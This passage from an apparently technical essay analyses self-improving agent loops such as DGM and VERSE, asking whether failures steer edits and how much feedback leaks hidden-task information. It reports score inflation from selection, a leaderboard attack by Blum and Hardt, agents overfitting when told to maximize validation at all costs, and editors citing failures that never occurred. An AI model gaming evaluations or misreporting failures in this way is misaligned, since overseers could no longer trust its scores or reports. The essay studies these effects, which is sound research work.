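and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, among other considerations. A machine where the job takes half of both resources scores −3. One where it takes half of the processor capacity but only an eighth of the memory scores −4.875, because the job would use up the processors and strand the memory.

During the search, a simulator scored candidates on historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best one, a formula, on more recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, and Google deployed it across all its data centers, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The formula has no adjustable constants, so it has little capacity to overfit to particular snapshots.

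Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the improvement on either the snapshots or the recent workloads, so the gap between the two again can't be calculated. They say only that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results. Those measurements are better evidence than another simulated test because they come from real jobs that arrived after the search ended.

Their test of code for multiplying matrices on Google's AI chips has a similar gap. They collected the matrix shapes that users needed, used half for the search and kept half for evaluation. The resulting rule for dividing up the work made the code 23% faster on average "across all kernels". If that average includes the shapes used in the search, it could combine a 30% gain on those shapes with a 16% gain on the ones kept for evaluation.

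When Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to improve entries for programming contests, they used public tests to guide the search and private tests for the reported score, which averaged 1923.5. To check for overfitting, they took the five best programs by public score and used the score of whichever did best on the private tests. The average rose only to 1927.0, and they concluded there was no significant evidence of overfitting. But this check shows only that the top public program did about as well on the private tests as the best of the five. The difference would also be small if all five had overfit to the public tests in the same way.

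ShinkaEvolve has also evolved a harness, which brings it closest to the agent loops. The harness calls a small language model up to ten times to solve a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Over 75 generations, the search scored each candidate three times on the same 30 problems from 2024. Lange and colleagues then tried the result on the 2023 and 2025 competitions. It improved on simpler harnesses in both years, by a larger margin in 2025. They suspect that the model had seen the 2023 problems in training, which would leave less to gain. The improvement also carried over to three other models, so at least part of it doesn't depend on the 2024 problems or on the model used in the search.

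## Does the observed failure shape the change?

FunSearch improved its packing rules without showing the model any failed programs. DGM shows its diagnosing model a failure, and its best agent rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. This may be because the edits fixed problems that appeared in the failure traces. Or the edits may have had little to do with the traces, and the ones that happened to help were kept.

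He's analysis of DGM's public logs tests whether the observed failure steers the edit. DGM draws the failed task at random, so if the failure does steer the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failures, and otherwise about as often. The idea goes back to a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who asked whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

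### Three measures of a repair

The *target* is the failure that the editor sees, and a child *repairs* a task if it solves a task that its parent failed. Suppose the parent fails 41 of 60 tasks and the target is an invoice task that involves dates, as do 10 of the other 40 failures. The child solves the invoice task, 3 of the 10 other date tasks and 3 of the remaining 30 failures, but it fails 4 tasks that its parent solved.

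| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Directedness | repair of the target (1 or 0) minus the repair rate of the parent's other failures | 1 − 6/40 = 0.85 |
| Category-level spread | repair rate of other failures in the target's category minus the rate outside it | 3/10 − 3/30 = 0.20 |
| Net score change | failures repaired minus correct answers broken, divided by all tasks | (7 − 4)/60 = 0.05 |

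Directedness means little for a single edit. If the child had missed the invoice task, the value would have been −0.15. But directedness averages zero over many edits that ignore their targets, whether those edits are good or bad. The loop selects only on the score, so it can't distinguish an edit that fixed its target from one that fixed something else.

### The result for DGM

The logs cover three versions of DGM on both SWE-bench and Polyglot: the normal system, one in which the initial agent makes every edit, and one that keeps no archive and always edits the latest working agent. In these six runs, 145 edits started from a failed task and produced a working child agent that DGM then tested on that task.

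The children repaired 8.3% of their targets (12 of 145) and 11.6% of their parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 children repaired its target, although edits that ignored the targets would have repaired an average of 2.8 of the 23 targets.

Ordinary significance tests are awkward here because each result influences which agents DGM edits later. He therefore uses an *e-value*, which works like a series of fair bets. For each edit, let q be the share of the parent's failures (including the target) that the child repaired, and let y be 1 if it repaired the target and 0 if not. A bet of size λ that the child repaired the target multiplies the bettor's money by

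1 + λ(y − q)

With q = 0.1 and a bet size of λ = 0.5, a repaired target multiplies the bettor's money by 1.45 and a missed one multiplies it by 0.95. If targets make no difference, a bettor who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 would be evidence at the 5% level that targets do make a difference. On DGM's logs, the bettor ended with 0.15, averaged over 20 bet sizes.

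If seeing the failure had raised the target's repair rate by 6 percentage points, He's reference test would have had a 72% chance of detecting the effect. For a 10-point increase, which would roughly double the repair rate, the chance would have been 96%. The test could easily have missed an increase of 2 or 3 points.

He also looked for broader effects, such as a failure in one Rust exercise leading to repairs in others, and found none. The proposals had little connection to the failures they targeted. In the main SWE-bench run, the probability that a proposal resembled the text of its own target more than that of another failure was 0.58, compared with 0.5 by chance.

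### Selection among edits with no average effect

A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average score change was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, or an estimated 6.4 after removing noise. This leaves ample variation for selection to act on, since child agents inherit much of their parents' advantage.

A simulation of DGM used edits whose true effects averaged zero. It also used the measured spread and noise, the observed share of edits that produced a working agent, and DGM's own rules for choosing parents. The table compares the best score in each SWE-bench run with the best scores in 2,000 simulated runs.

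| Version | Real run | Simulated median | Middle 90% of simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Because the simulation takes its inputs from the runs it reproduces and its ranges are wide, it shows that selection alone could have produced the rise, but not that it did. The run without an archive is more direct evidence about the edits, because each working child replaces its parent regardless of score. It started at 20% and never exceeded 23.3%. He calculates that an average gain of more than about half a point per edit would be hard to reconcile with those scores.

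Zhang and colleagues concluded from the same three versions that both the archive and self-improvement are essential. He's analysis agrees about the archive but suggests self-improvement matters less. Better agents did not make better edits, but they produced working code more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts succeeded when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the initial agent edited them. Self-editing may have helped mainly by providing more candidates to select from.

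### Why the logs may still be useful

A general repair can be valuable and have zero directedness. Suppose all of a solver's failures come from not running the project's tests. An editor that learns this from the invoice trace can fix every failure at once, so the target gains no more than the others. If the failures instead have ten equally common causes and the editor always fixes the cause shown in the trace, it repairs every target but only about 10% of other failures, so directedness is about 0.9.

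DGM prompts for general improvements, so this objection has some merit. But a general edit that removes the cause of the observed failure should still be more likely to fix that failure than others, unless all the failures share the cause. DGM's repair rates are low, so probably few edits removed a cause shared by all the failures.

It is more plausible that many edits never addressed the cause of the failure. If the model can't work out the right patch, a better editing tool won't help, however good the diagnosis. About 17% of failures in the main SWE-bench run showed a measurable sign of a harness problem, such as an empty patch, though the others may have had harness causes too. A correct repair may also be insufficient if, for example, the solver starts running the tests and then runs out of time.

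Diagnosis may not be the bottleneck. Across the three SWE-bench runs, edits that pursued one of the designers' goals changed the score by an average of 0.34 points, compared with 0.33 for edits that started from a failure.

### Experiments with the failure in full view

In DGM, the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. In two other experiments, the model making the change saw the failure directly. The first used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer reasoning questions under a short set of written instructions. The same model then read a question it had answered wrongly, its response and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions.

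Here the observed failure did shape the edit. When the starting instructions were three sensible lines, edits repaired 51.9% of the failures they targeted and 27.4% of other failures. Yet accuracy fell by an average of 19.0 points from 79.4%, because a typical edit repaired about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers.

More than half of the broken answers failed because they hit the length limit, used the wrong format or had no answer line. One of the original lines controlled length and format, and most edits rewrote it. Edits that kept the line lost 4.9 points, while those that changed it lost 26.0. More lenient scoring and a longer limit recovered about half of the overall loss. Showing a failure to the editor probably didn't cause the loss, since three edits made without one lost even more, 35.4 points on average.

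He then added three bad rules to the instructions, including one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. The solver did not follow one of the rules, but the other two caused many failures. This time the edits repaired 60.7% of their targets and 24.4% of other failures. They also repaired other failures in the target's category 21.1 points more often than failures in other categories, and accuracy rose by 5.4 points.

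These scores come from the same questions that supplied the failures. The second experiment used 240 questions reserved for reporting, kept the format rules where the editor couldn't change them, and followed an analysis plan written in advance. For each target, He compared an edit based on its own failure with one based on another failure from the same category. With Qwen3-4B, the repair rate was 20.0 percentage points higher for edits based on the target's own failure (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). With Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 6.7 points and could be due to chance.

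Repairing the target still did not reliably help on new questions. With the clean instructions, Qwen3-4B's edits lowered accuracy on the reserved questions by 0.2 to 1.0 points. With a planted rounding rule, they raised it by 2.2 to 4.4 points. Where the edit was made could matter more than which failure prompted it. When the failure came from an unrelated category, edits restricted to the arithmetic instructions repaired 65% of the errors that the rule caused on new questions, while edits that could change everything repaired 8%.

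He also tested a solver that writes short programs to query a shop database. Failures in one family of tasks often had the same cause, such as reading only the first page of orders. Another failure from the same family was as useful to the editor as the target's own. When He told the editor which part of the code to change, accuracy on new tasks rose by 11.2 points. It also rose by 9.8 points for a solver without planted bugs, which made systematic mistakes of its own, so shared causes can be useful even when they aren't planted.

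In one experiment, the choice of editing procedure mattered little over several rounds. The experiment compared two eight-step loops using Qwen3-4B with GEPA at a similar budget. One loop rewrote all the instructions, and the other changed a single section. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the held-out questions, in percentage points.

| Starting instructions | Rewrite everything | Change one section | GEPA |
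|---|---|---|---|
| With the rounding rule | +14.5 | +13.3 | +14.4 |
| Clean | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

All three improved by removing the rounding rule. With only eight runs of each loop and four of GEPA per starting point, smaller differences could have gone unnoticed. The instructions with the planted rule also left more room for improvement, so it is hard to attribute the gains to the shared cause alone.

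### Wrong feedback can work too

If a prompt optimizer learns from the details of each failure, false feedback should harm it. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. In the main method, a model critiques an answer, turns the critique into advice about the prompt and then rewrites the prompt. In some runs, the researchers replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones.

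Accuracy on unseen questions did not fall significantly on any of the three datasets. With 30 runs per setting, each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large drop (0.8 standard deviations). Settings where the optimizer also used a validation set to choose prompts had only five runs each and a 12% chance of detecting a drop that size, so the lack of a significant drop there is weak evidence that accuracy held up.

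Removing the answers altogether hurt performance on the logic puzzles. A wrong answer may still be useful because it shows what an answer should look like. Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly learns general habits, such as reasoning step by step or staying within a length limit, and rarely learns from any one question.

One of their best prompts worked because of a mistake. In the logic puzzles, the solver has to decide which characters are telling the truth, and sometimes there isn't enough information to decide. A model acting as critic wrongly said that one such puzzle had a definite answer. The optimizer turned this into a rule that all the puzzles have definite answers. The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because the solver had been answering "unknown" far too often.

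Selection also helped on the logic puzzles. Generating five prompts at each step and keeping the best one if it beat the current prompt worked better than accepting every new prompt. Testing only one new prompt per step brought no significant gain, so the advantage seems to have come mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt.

The choice of examples still matters. In *STEVE* (2026), one round of feedback on failed cases raised accuracy, while feedback on correctly handled cases lowered it sharply.

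### Misread traces

An editor can also see the right failure and misdiagnose it. Another of He's planted rules told the solver to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the answer key had "5". He examined 12 edits prompted by such failures. In six of them, the editor blamed the solver for breaking the rule, although the solver had followed it. None of the 12 edits stopped the rule from causing errors, and two stated the rule more firmly.

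Editors sometimes report failures that never happened. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal and labeled as legal. When the records had no noticeable pattern, none of 60 runs added a guard against breaking a special rule. When a few games happened to repeat a square, 15 of 60 runs added one and cited violations that had not occurred. One model accounted for 11 of the 15. The effect disappeared when the prompt no longer presupposed failures, which is a reason for caution about prompts that ask an editor what went wrong.

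*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model can locate a fault by reading. The researchers inserted known faults into recordings of successful coding runs and replayed them. In the 1,354 diagnosed runs that failed as a result, the model listed the right type of fault among its suspects 98.7% of the time, but named the faulty step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. Faults in real failures were probably harder to locate. In 208 failed runs with human annotations, the model's choice matched a marked step 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random guess.

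Their theory explains why more reading may not help. Suppose a command failed either because its time limit was too short or because an argument was wrong, and each cause needs a different repair. Let λ be the probability of the timeout before anyone looks at the evidence. Let β₀ measure how much the evidence overlaps between the two causes, from 0 if it settles the question to 1 if it is equally likely under both. An editor that only rereads the evidence will choose the wrong repair with probability at least

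λ(1 − λ)β₀²

With λ = 0.5 and β₀ = 0.8, this is 16%, however carefully the editor reads.

Running a check adds evidence. If check number j reduces the overlap to at most ρⱼ times its previous value, the best possible decision after n checks is wrong with probability at most

½ β₀ρ₁ρ₂…ρₙ

Suppose the timeout repair makes the task pass 80% of the time if a timeout was the cause and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Then ρ = √(0.8 × 0.1) + √(0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.71 for each independent run. The upper limit on the error falls to 14% after three runs and 5% after six.

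The theorem assumes that one of the editor's two options is the right repair, but real editors often don't have the right repair among their options. In VERSE's experiments, the draft fixed a failing task it was meant to fix in only 17 of 170 draft evaluations.

### Testing a draft before submitting it

VERSE can be added to an existing harness optimizer. Its *trace minimization* replays parts of a failed run to look for a small set of steps that still makes the same tests fail. In one 103-step run with 14 failing tests, the system rejected two early selections because they reproduced only five of the failures, then accepted a 12-step selection that reproduced all 14. Across failed runs, the median length fell from 129 steps to 8 after minimization.

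The editor also gets three tools for running checks. It can try a draft on up to three tasks, replay a failure to see whether it recurs, or change one step and replay the rest to see whether that step matters. A fix counts only if the draft passes a task twice, since a single pass may be luck.

A simpler experiment first motivated such checks. Wang and colleagues ran Meta-Harness for six rounds on SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of GitHub issues. In some versions, the editor could run its draft on a training task before submitting it. In some, it could also rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes between rounds. The table gives accuracy on 108 tasks kept out of the search, on which the initial harness scored 34.0%.

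| Editor can rewrite its own harness | Editor can test drafts | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 39.2% |
| Yes | No | 31.8% |
| No | Yes | 39.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 41.1% |

Checks appear to have made a large difference for an editor that could rewrite itself, from 31.8% to 41.1%. The gain was only 0.6 points, well within the noise, for an editor that couldn't.

Each row comes from a single evolution run, so even the large difference is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues repeated several methods three times with other models, the selected harnesses from the same method differed by up to 4.3 points and the final ones by up to 9. In the run that scored 31.8%, no evolved harness beat the initial one on the validation tasks, so that figure is a second measurement of the initial harness, which had scored 34.0%. The last evolved harness also scored 31.8%.

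The records of the two self-rewriting runs suggest that checks help the editor avoid submitting code that causes errors, a more basic benefit than telling two causes apart. Without checks, the editor submitted code that caused errors in 13 of 50 validation runs, and it didn't notice until the next round. When it had checks, it ran its first draft on a real task, and the version it submitted raised no errors in validation.

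The full VERSE system, including self-rewriting, improved the selected harness by about 1 to 5 points for all four optimizers that Wang and colleagues tested, again with one run each. How much the checks contributed is less clear. With AHE, an optimizer whose editor reads condensed reports of failures, VERSE's tools raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0% without self-rewriting. Removing the execution checks lowered accuracy only to 37.7%, while removing the failure analysis and trace minimization lowered it to 35.8%. The editor had made little use of the checks. Its first nine calls to them all showed that its drafts didn't work, and it stopped testing after the second round.

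With Meta-Harness, adding the tools without self-rewriting lowered accuracy from 39.2% to 34.6%. The editor kept testing its drafts, but only on tasks that were already failing, so it couldn't detect whether an edit broke something that worked. Across 18 runs, submitted edits broke almost as many validation tasks (134) as they fixed (148), close to the balance in DGM. Editors that could rewrite themselves often learned to check for such damage. They included an already solved task in 34 of 81 draft evaluations, compared with 2 of 89 for editors that couldn't rewrite themselves.

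## How much feedback can reveal about hidden tasks

The editor in VERSE never sees the text, tests or traces of the 50 validation tasks. But after each round it learns the agent's validation accuracy and which tasks its latest edit fixed or broke, and it can use both to write the next edit. The validation score can therefore drift away from the agent's true accuracy. We can put an upper bound on this drift, without knowing anything about the editor, by counting the different feedback messages it could have received.

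### Adaptive data analysis

The method comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies what happens when people choose an analysis after seeing earlier results on the same data. The field's central finding is that limiting the information that earlier steps reveal also limits the bias in later ones (Smith, 2017, *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*).

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began this line of work with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. Ordinary statistical guarantees apply when the analyst chooses every question before seeing the data. The analyst can then use one dataset to answer a huge number of questions, because the number of data points needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If questions can depend on earlier answers, and those answers are exact averages, the data needed can grow in direct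 proportion to the number of questions. The analyst can ask about many overlapping groups of data points, reconstruct nearly the whole dataset from the averages, and then ask a question whose answer on this dataset is far from the truth.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack of this type on the public leaderboard of a machine learning competition. Participants submit a yes-or-no label for each test item and see only their score. The attacker submits many sets of random labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. The kept sets match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 800 random submissions on 4,000 items would produce labels that score about 60%, although the same method would get only 50% right on new items. The attacker uses only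 one bit of information from each score, namely whether it was at least 50%.

### Counting the possible replies

Suppose there are m hidden tasks. A reply of "improved" or "not improved" has two possible values. A score has m + 1 possible values, since the agent can solve any number of tasks from none to all. A list of changes marks each task as fixed, broken or unchanged, so it has at most 3ᵐ possible values.

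The most information a reply can carry is the logarithm of the number of values it can take. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, and one bit is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

| Reply after one round | Possible values, at most | Information in nats, at most | With 50 tasks | With 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improved or not | 2 | log 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Score | m + 1 | log(m + 1) | 3.9 | 8.5 |
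| List of tasks fixed or broken | 3ᵐ | m log 3 | 55 | 5,493 |
| Traces of 1,000 tokens per task | 100,000^(1,000m) | 1,000m log 100,000 | 576,000 | 58 million |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and very short traces. Over several rounds, the numbers of possible values multiply, so their logarithms add. For example, six scores on 50 tasks can carry up to 23.6 nats.

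### The counting bound

If an editor receives one bit about the hidden tasks before each of six edits, and its training data and random seeds are fixed in advance, only those bits can change what it does. There are then two possible versions of the agent after the first edit, four after the second, and so on up to 64 after the sixth. Including the starting agent, there are 127 possible agents, and in principle someone could list them all before drawing the hidden tasks. Blum and Hardt use a tree of this kind in their proof.

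For an agent fixed before the tasks are drawn, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how misleading the score can be. If the tasks are independent draws from the same source, the probability that the score misses the agent's true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2mε²)

With 50 tasks and a margin of 25 points (ε = 0.25), this is 0.4%. The loop will build only seven of the 127 agents, and which seven depends on the hidden tasks. But if all 127 scores are within the margin, so are the scores of the seven it builds. The probability that at least one of the 127 scores falls outside the margin is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, 127 × 0.4% ≈ 49%. Lowering this sum to 5% takes a margin of 29 points with 50 tasks, or 2.9 points with 5,000.

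For T rounds and |F| possible feedback histories, there are at most (T + 1)|F| agents. Setting the sum of their error probabilities equal to δ and solving for the margin gives

ε = √[(log |F| + log(2(T + 1)/δ)) / (2m)]

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score in the run is within ε of its true value. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for VERSE. Their count of agents is slightly too high, which raises the margin in the example from 29 to 31 points.

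*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the underlying principle. If an error has probability at most β for every fixed k-bit message, then choosing the message after looking at the data raises that probability to at most 2ᵏβ.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the harness, so it is the same whether the editor writes ten lines or ten thousand. But it assumes that the feedback is the editor's only source of information about the hidden tasks, so the count leaves out anything the model remembers from its training data. It also assumes that the tasks are independent. Fifty bug reports from three projects may provide much less evidence than fifty from separate projects.

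### The mutual-information version

Counting overstates the information in feedback because it treats all replies as equally informative, and many are predictable. If 95% of edits bring no improvement, an improved-or-not reply carries 0.20 nats on average, instead of the 0.69 it would carry if both answers were equally likely.

*Mutual information* takes this into account. Let D be the hidden tasks and their results, and let A be the agent that the loop selects. Their mutual information is

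I(D; A) = Σ p(d, a) log [p(d, a) / (p(d) p(a))]

Here p(d, a) is the probability of getting both the tasks d and the agent a, p(d) and p(a) are their separate probabilities, and the sum runs over all pairs of d and a. The result is zero if the agent doesn't depend on the hidden tasks. It can't exceed the *entropy* of A, Σ p(a) log(1/p(a)), which is the logarithm of the number of possible agents if all are equally likely and smaller otherwise.

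Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

|E[score − true accuracy]| ≤ √(2σ² I(D; A) / m)

E is the average over draws of the hidden tasks and runs of the loop. σ is a sub-Gaussian parameter that limits how widely a single task's result can vary. For results between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so the right-hand side is at most √(I(D; A) / (2m)).

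Their theorem builds on *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015), which showed that a similar quantity limits selection bias. When an analyst picks the highest of n independent, normally distributed scores with the same true mean, the bias is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations, and this limit becomes nearly exact as n grows. For the 80 equally good coding agents in the opening example, the limit is 15 points, compared with an actual bias of about 12.5. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) later obtained a smaller limit from the information that the output contains about each data point separately.

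Limiting mutual information, the average amount revealed, gives a weaker guarantee than the counting bound, as Dwork and colleagues point out in their 2015 paper. Suppose a fixed agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a wildly misleading score. A one-bit message can raise this to two in a million at most. By their formula, one bit of mutual information allows a probability as high as 2.5%, because a loop could reveal almost nothing in most runs and a great deal in a few.

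### VERSE's bound for six rounds

Wang and colleagues use Xu and Raginsky's theorem to limit the *expected optimism* of the selected harness, their term for its average generalization gap. This is at most

√[(H(F | U) + log(T + 1)) / (2m)]

H(F | U) is the entropy of all the feedback, given the training data and random seeds U. The term log(T + 1) accounts for the final choice among the starting harness and the T edited ones. Since H(F | U) can't exceed log |F|, the counts in the table above are enough to calculate a limit.

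For six rounds with a score each round and 50 tasks, log |F| is 6 × log 51 = 23.6. Adding log 7 = 1.9 gives 25.5, dividing by 100 gives 0.255, and the square root is 0.505, or about 50 points. The same calculation gives the other limits, in percentage points:

| Feedback in each of six rounds | 50 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| Improved or not | 24.7 | 2.5 |
| Score | 50.5 | 7.3 |
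| List of tasks fixed or broken | 182 | 182 |

Without feedback, only selection bias remains, because the loop still picks the best of seven scores. If all seven harnesses had a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors, the bias would be about 9.6 points by the approximation from the opening section, so the limit of 14.0 is already somewhat pessimistic.

The limit of 182 points for lists is uninformative, because no gap can exceed 100 points. More tasks don't help, since each one adds log 3 nats per round to the numerator and the list grows as fast as the evidence does. For large m the limit settles at √(T log 3 / 2), which is 74 points for one round and exceeds 100 for two. Using the entropy instead of the count lowers the limit, but not enough to make it informative. If each edit changed the outcome of 10% of tasks, half of them fixed and half broken, a list for 50 tasks would carry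 at most 20 nats instead of 55, and the limit for six rounds would still be 110 points.

VERSE itself returns such a list. The list names at most 30 of the 50 tasks, which lowers the maximum only from about 55 to 53 nats, and the feedback also includes error messages and rerun results. The bound therefore doesn't certify VERSE's own validation scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is informative only when log |F| is small relative to m.

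Benchmark designers can also use the formula to decide how many hidden tasks to include. To keep the limit at 5 points over six rounds, a benchmark would need about 390 hidden tasks with no feedback, 1,220 with one bit of feedback per round, and 11,600 with a score per round. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in total.

### Summaries of traces

Some loops give the editor a summary instead of the trace. The *data-processing inequality* states that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. A summary written from a trace alone can't reveal more about the hidden tasks than the trace does, and neither can an edit based on that summary. Xu and Raginsky apply this to a chain in which a learning algorithm sees only a processed version Y of the data:

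I(D; A) ≤ min{I(D; Y), I(Y; A)}

Feedback can reveal no more about hidden tasks than the most restrictive step it passes through allows. The limit a summary inherits from the trace is too high to be useful, but strictly capping the summary's length can give a much lower one. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) derives such a limit for an AI agent that has used the validation data and passes one short message to a fresh agent that hasn't. With a message of at most 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the bound on overfitting is about 20 points at 95% confidence, but with 50 examples it is uninformative.

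The inequality applies only if the summary depends on nothing but the trace. DGM's proposals don't meet this condition, because o1 also reads the hidden tests.

The inequality limits how much information reaches the editor but doesn't limit how easy that information is to use. A summary can contain less information than the trace and still lead to more overfitting if it includes a detail that the editor would have missed in the trace.

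A hundred short summaries can reveal as much as one long one, because information accumulates across rounds. By the chain rule for mutual information, the total information revealed is at most the sum of the new information from each round.

### Instructions to stay general

An instruction to stay general, like the one DGM gives o1, does nothing to the counting bound, because the forbidden messages are still possible.

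In principle, the mutual-information bound can be tighter if the model obeys the rule, since I(D; A) may be lower, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing how often the model breaks the rule. Even perfect obedience wouldn't bring I(D; A) to zero, because the choice between two pieces of general advice, such as "run the tests before finishing" and "read the whole file before editing," can still depend on the hidden tasks.

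Restrictions enforced by code do lower the bound. Suppose a program lets the diagnosing model pick only one of eight prewritten tips per round. Six rounds then carry at most 6 × log 8 = 12.5 nats, which limits expected optimism to 38 points with 50 tasks and 3.8 points with 5,000. Bertran and colleagues use code to keep the validation examples out of the agent's workspace, and their evaluation program returns only a score or, in some experiments, a single bit.

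Instructions may still affect how much an agent overfits in practice. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize validation performance at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Ordinary runs showed little overfitting. Both the access and the prompt changed, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the prompt.

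### Possible and actual leakage

A bound on possible leakage covers even the most damaging editor, such as one that works like Blum and Hardt's attacker. Their attack inflates scores in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n labels. The counting bound grows at the same rate when each submission reveals one bit, so it is not hopelessly loose in the worst case. But the attacker can choose each label separately, while an editor changes a harness that then has to solve the tasks. To carry out the same attack, the editor would need a harness that recognizes individual tasks and treats them differently.

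Ordinary users of a leaderboard also behave differently from an attacker. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality competition, scored publicly on 3,600 items. The counting bound would be useless if it treated that many precise scores as one long message. Yet the submissions showed little overfitting, and the top 50 did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, apparently by chance.

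Agent loops can be just as far from the limit. In the video experiments, Lin and colleagues measured average gaps of only 2.0 to 3.2 points, even though some editors saw the actual questions and videos. In DGM, o1 read tasks' hidden tests, but He found no sign that the resulting agents repaired those tasks more often than others.

One reason is that information about the tasks is not always information about the error in the score. Russo and Zou give the example of an analyst who picks the measurement with the largest variance and reports its mean. The choice depends heavily on the data, but for independent, normally distributed data the reported mean is unbiased, because the sample mean and variance are independent. Similarly, an editor might learn from a trace that a tool crashes on long files in the hidden tasks, but fixing the crash will help on other tasks too.

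The choice also reveals little about random variation in a particular sample if one harness is so much better that almost any sample would select it. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, one of which was truly better, and found that selection bias shrank as that candidate's advantage grew.

Still, a small gap between validation and test scores is not guaranteed. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a loop used the same 20 questions to propose changes and to decide which to accept. The average validation gain over repeated runs reached 24.4 points, but the gain on 100 separate test questions was smaller. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that keeping the best-scoring candidates was enough to inflate scores in a program search, even though nobody had told the model to exploit the evaluator.

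## What happens when the editor sees more

The bounds above limit how far an editor could overfit in the worst case. Lin and colleagues measured how much editors overfit in practice and whether that depends on what they see. They ran the same loop 27 times, varying only what the editor could see of the validation questions.

### Three views of the same questions

The solver was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that answers multiple-choice questions about videos, and the editor was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A harness determines which frames the solver receives, how often it is called and how its answers are combined. Each run started from six simple hand-written harnesses and lasted 30 rounds, with three new harnesses per round.

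| Condition | What the editor sees of each validation question |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only | The letter the solver chose, whether it was correct, and about ten usage counts, such as frames and model calls |
| With traces | Also the question, the answer options and the full record of the attempt |
| With video | Also frames from the video on request, plus written advice against overfitting |

Even the outcomes reveal some answers, because a letter marked correct is the answer to that question. But in all three conditions, an automatic check rejected any harness that contained a large lookup table or tried to identify the question, so a harness could not simply store the answer key.

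The 1,337 questions came from LongVideoBench and refer to particular moments in long videos, so the text of a question reveals a lot about what a harness has to find. Lin and colleagues used 446, 668 or 1,003 of the questions for validation and held out the rest for reporting. They ran each condition three times with each split.

### Taking a score difference apart

The loop acts on a *verdict*, the validation score of a new harness minus the score of the current champion. Lin and colleagues write it as a sum of four terms:

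verdict = Δ + S − ω + ε

Δ is the true gain in accuracy on new questions. S is now the difference in validation fit between the two harnesses. ω is the champion inflation described earlier. ε is the remaining noise, which averages zero.

Suppose the champion has a true accuracy of 66%, fit adds 1.5 points, and luck adds 1, so it scores 68.5%. A new harness has a true accuracy of 67%, gains 1 point from fit and nothing from luck, and scores 68%. With ω = 1, the verdict is 1 − 0.5 − 1 + 0 = −0.5, so the loop rejects a harness whose true accuracy is 1 point higher.

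Nobody can split a single verdict this way, because the loop sees only the total. Across many harnesses from one run, however, it is possible to estimate how much each part contributes to the spread of validation scores. Champion inflation drops out, since it lowers every verdict against the same champion equally. The other three shares are

transferable share = Cov(V, T) / Var(V)

noise share = Var(V₁ − V₂) / (4 Var(V))

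validation-fit share = 1 − transferable share − noise share

V is a harness's validation accuracy, T is its held-out accuracy, and V₁ and V₂ are its accuracies on two random halves of the validation questions. The variances and the covariance are taken over the harnesses.

True quality is the only thing V and T have in common, so their covariance reflects only true quality. The transferable share is also the slope of the regression of held-out score on validation score, so a harness that leads by one point on validation leads by that fraction of a point, on average, on held-out questions.

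The difference between a harness's scores on the two halves isolates the noise, because true quality and validation fit raise both scores and cancel out. Each half has half the questions, so its score has twice the noise variance of the full-set score. Taking the difference doubles the variance again, so the formula divides by 4. Validation fit is the share left after subtracting true quality and noise, so it includes any error in those two estimates.

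### Larger gaps and less transfer

The table shows the average gap between validation and held-out accuracy, the three shares, and the average accuracy of the nine winners in each condition. The winner of a run is the harness with the highest validation score.

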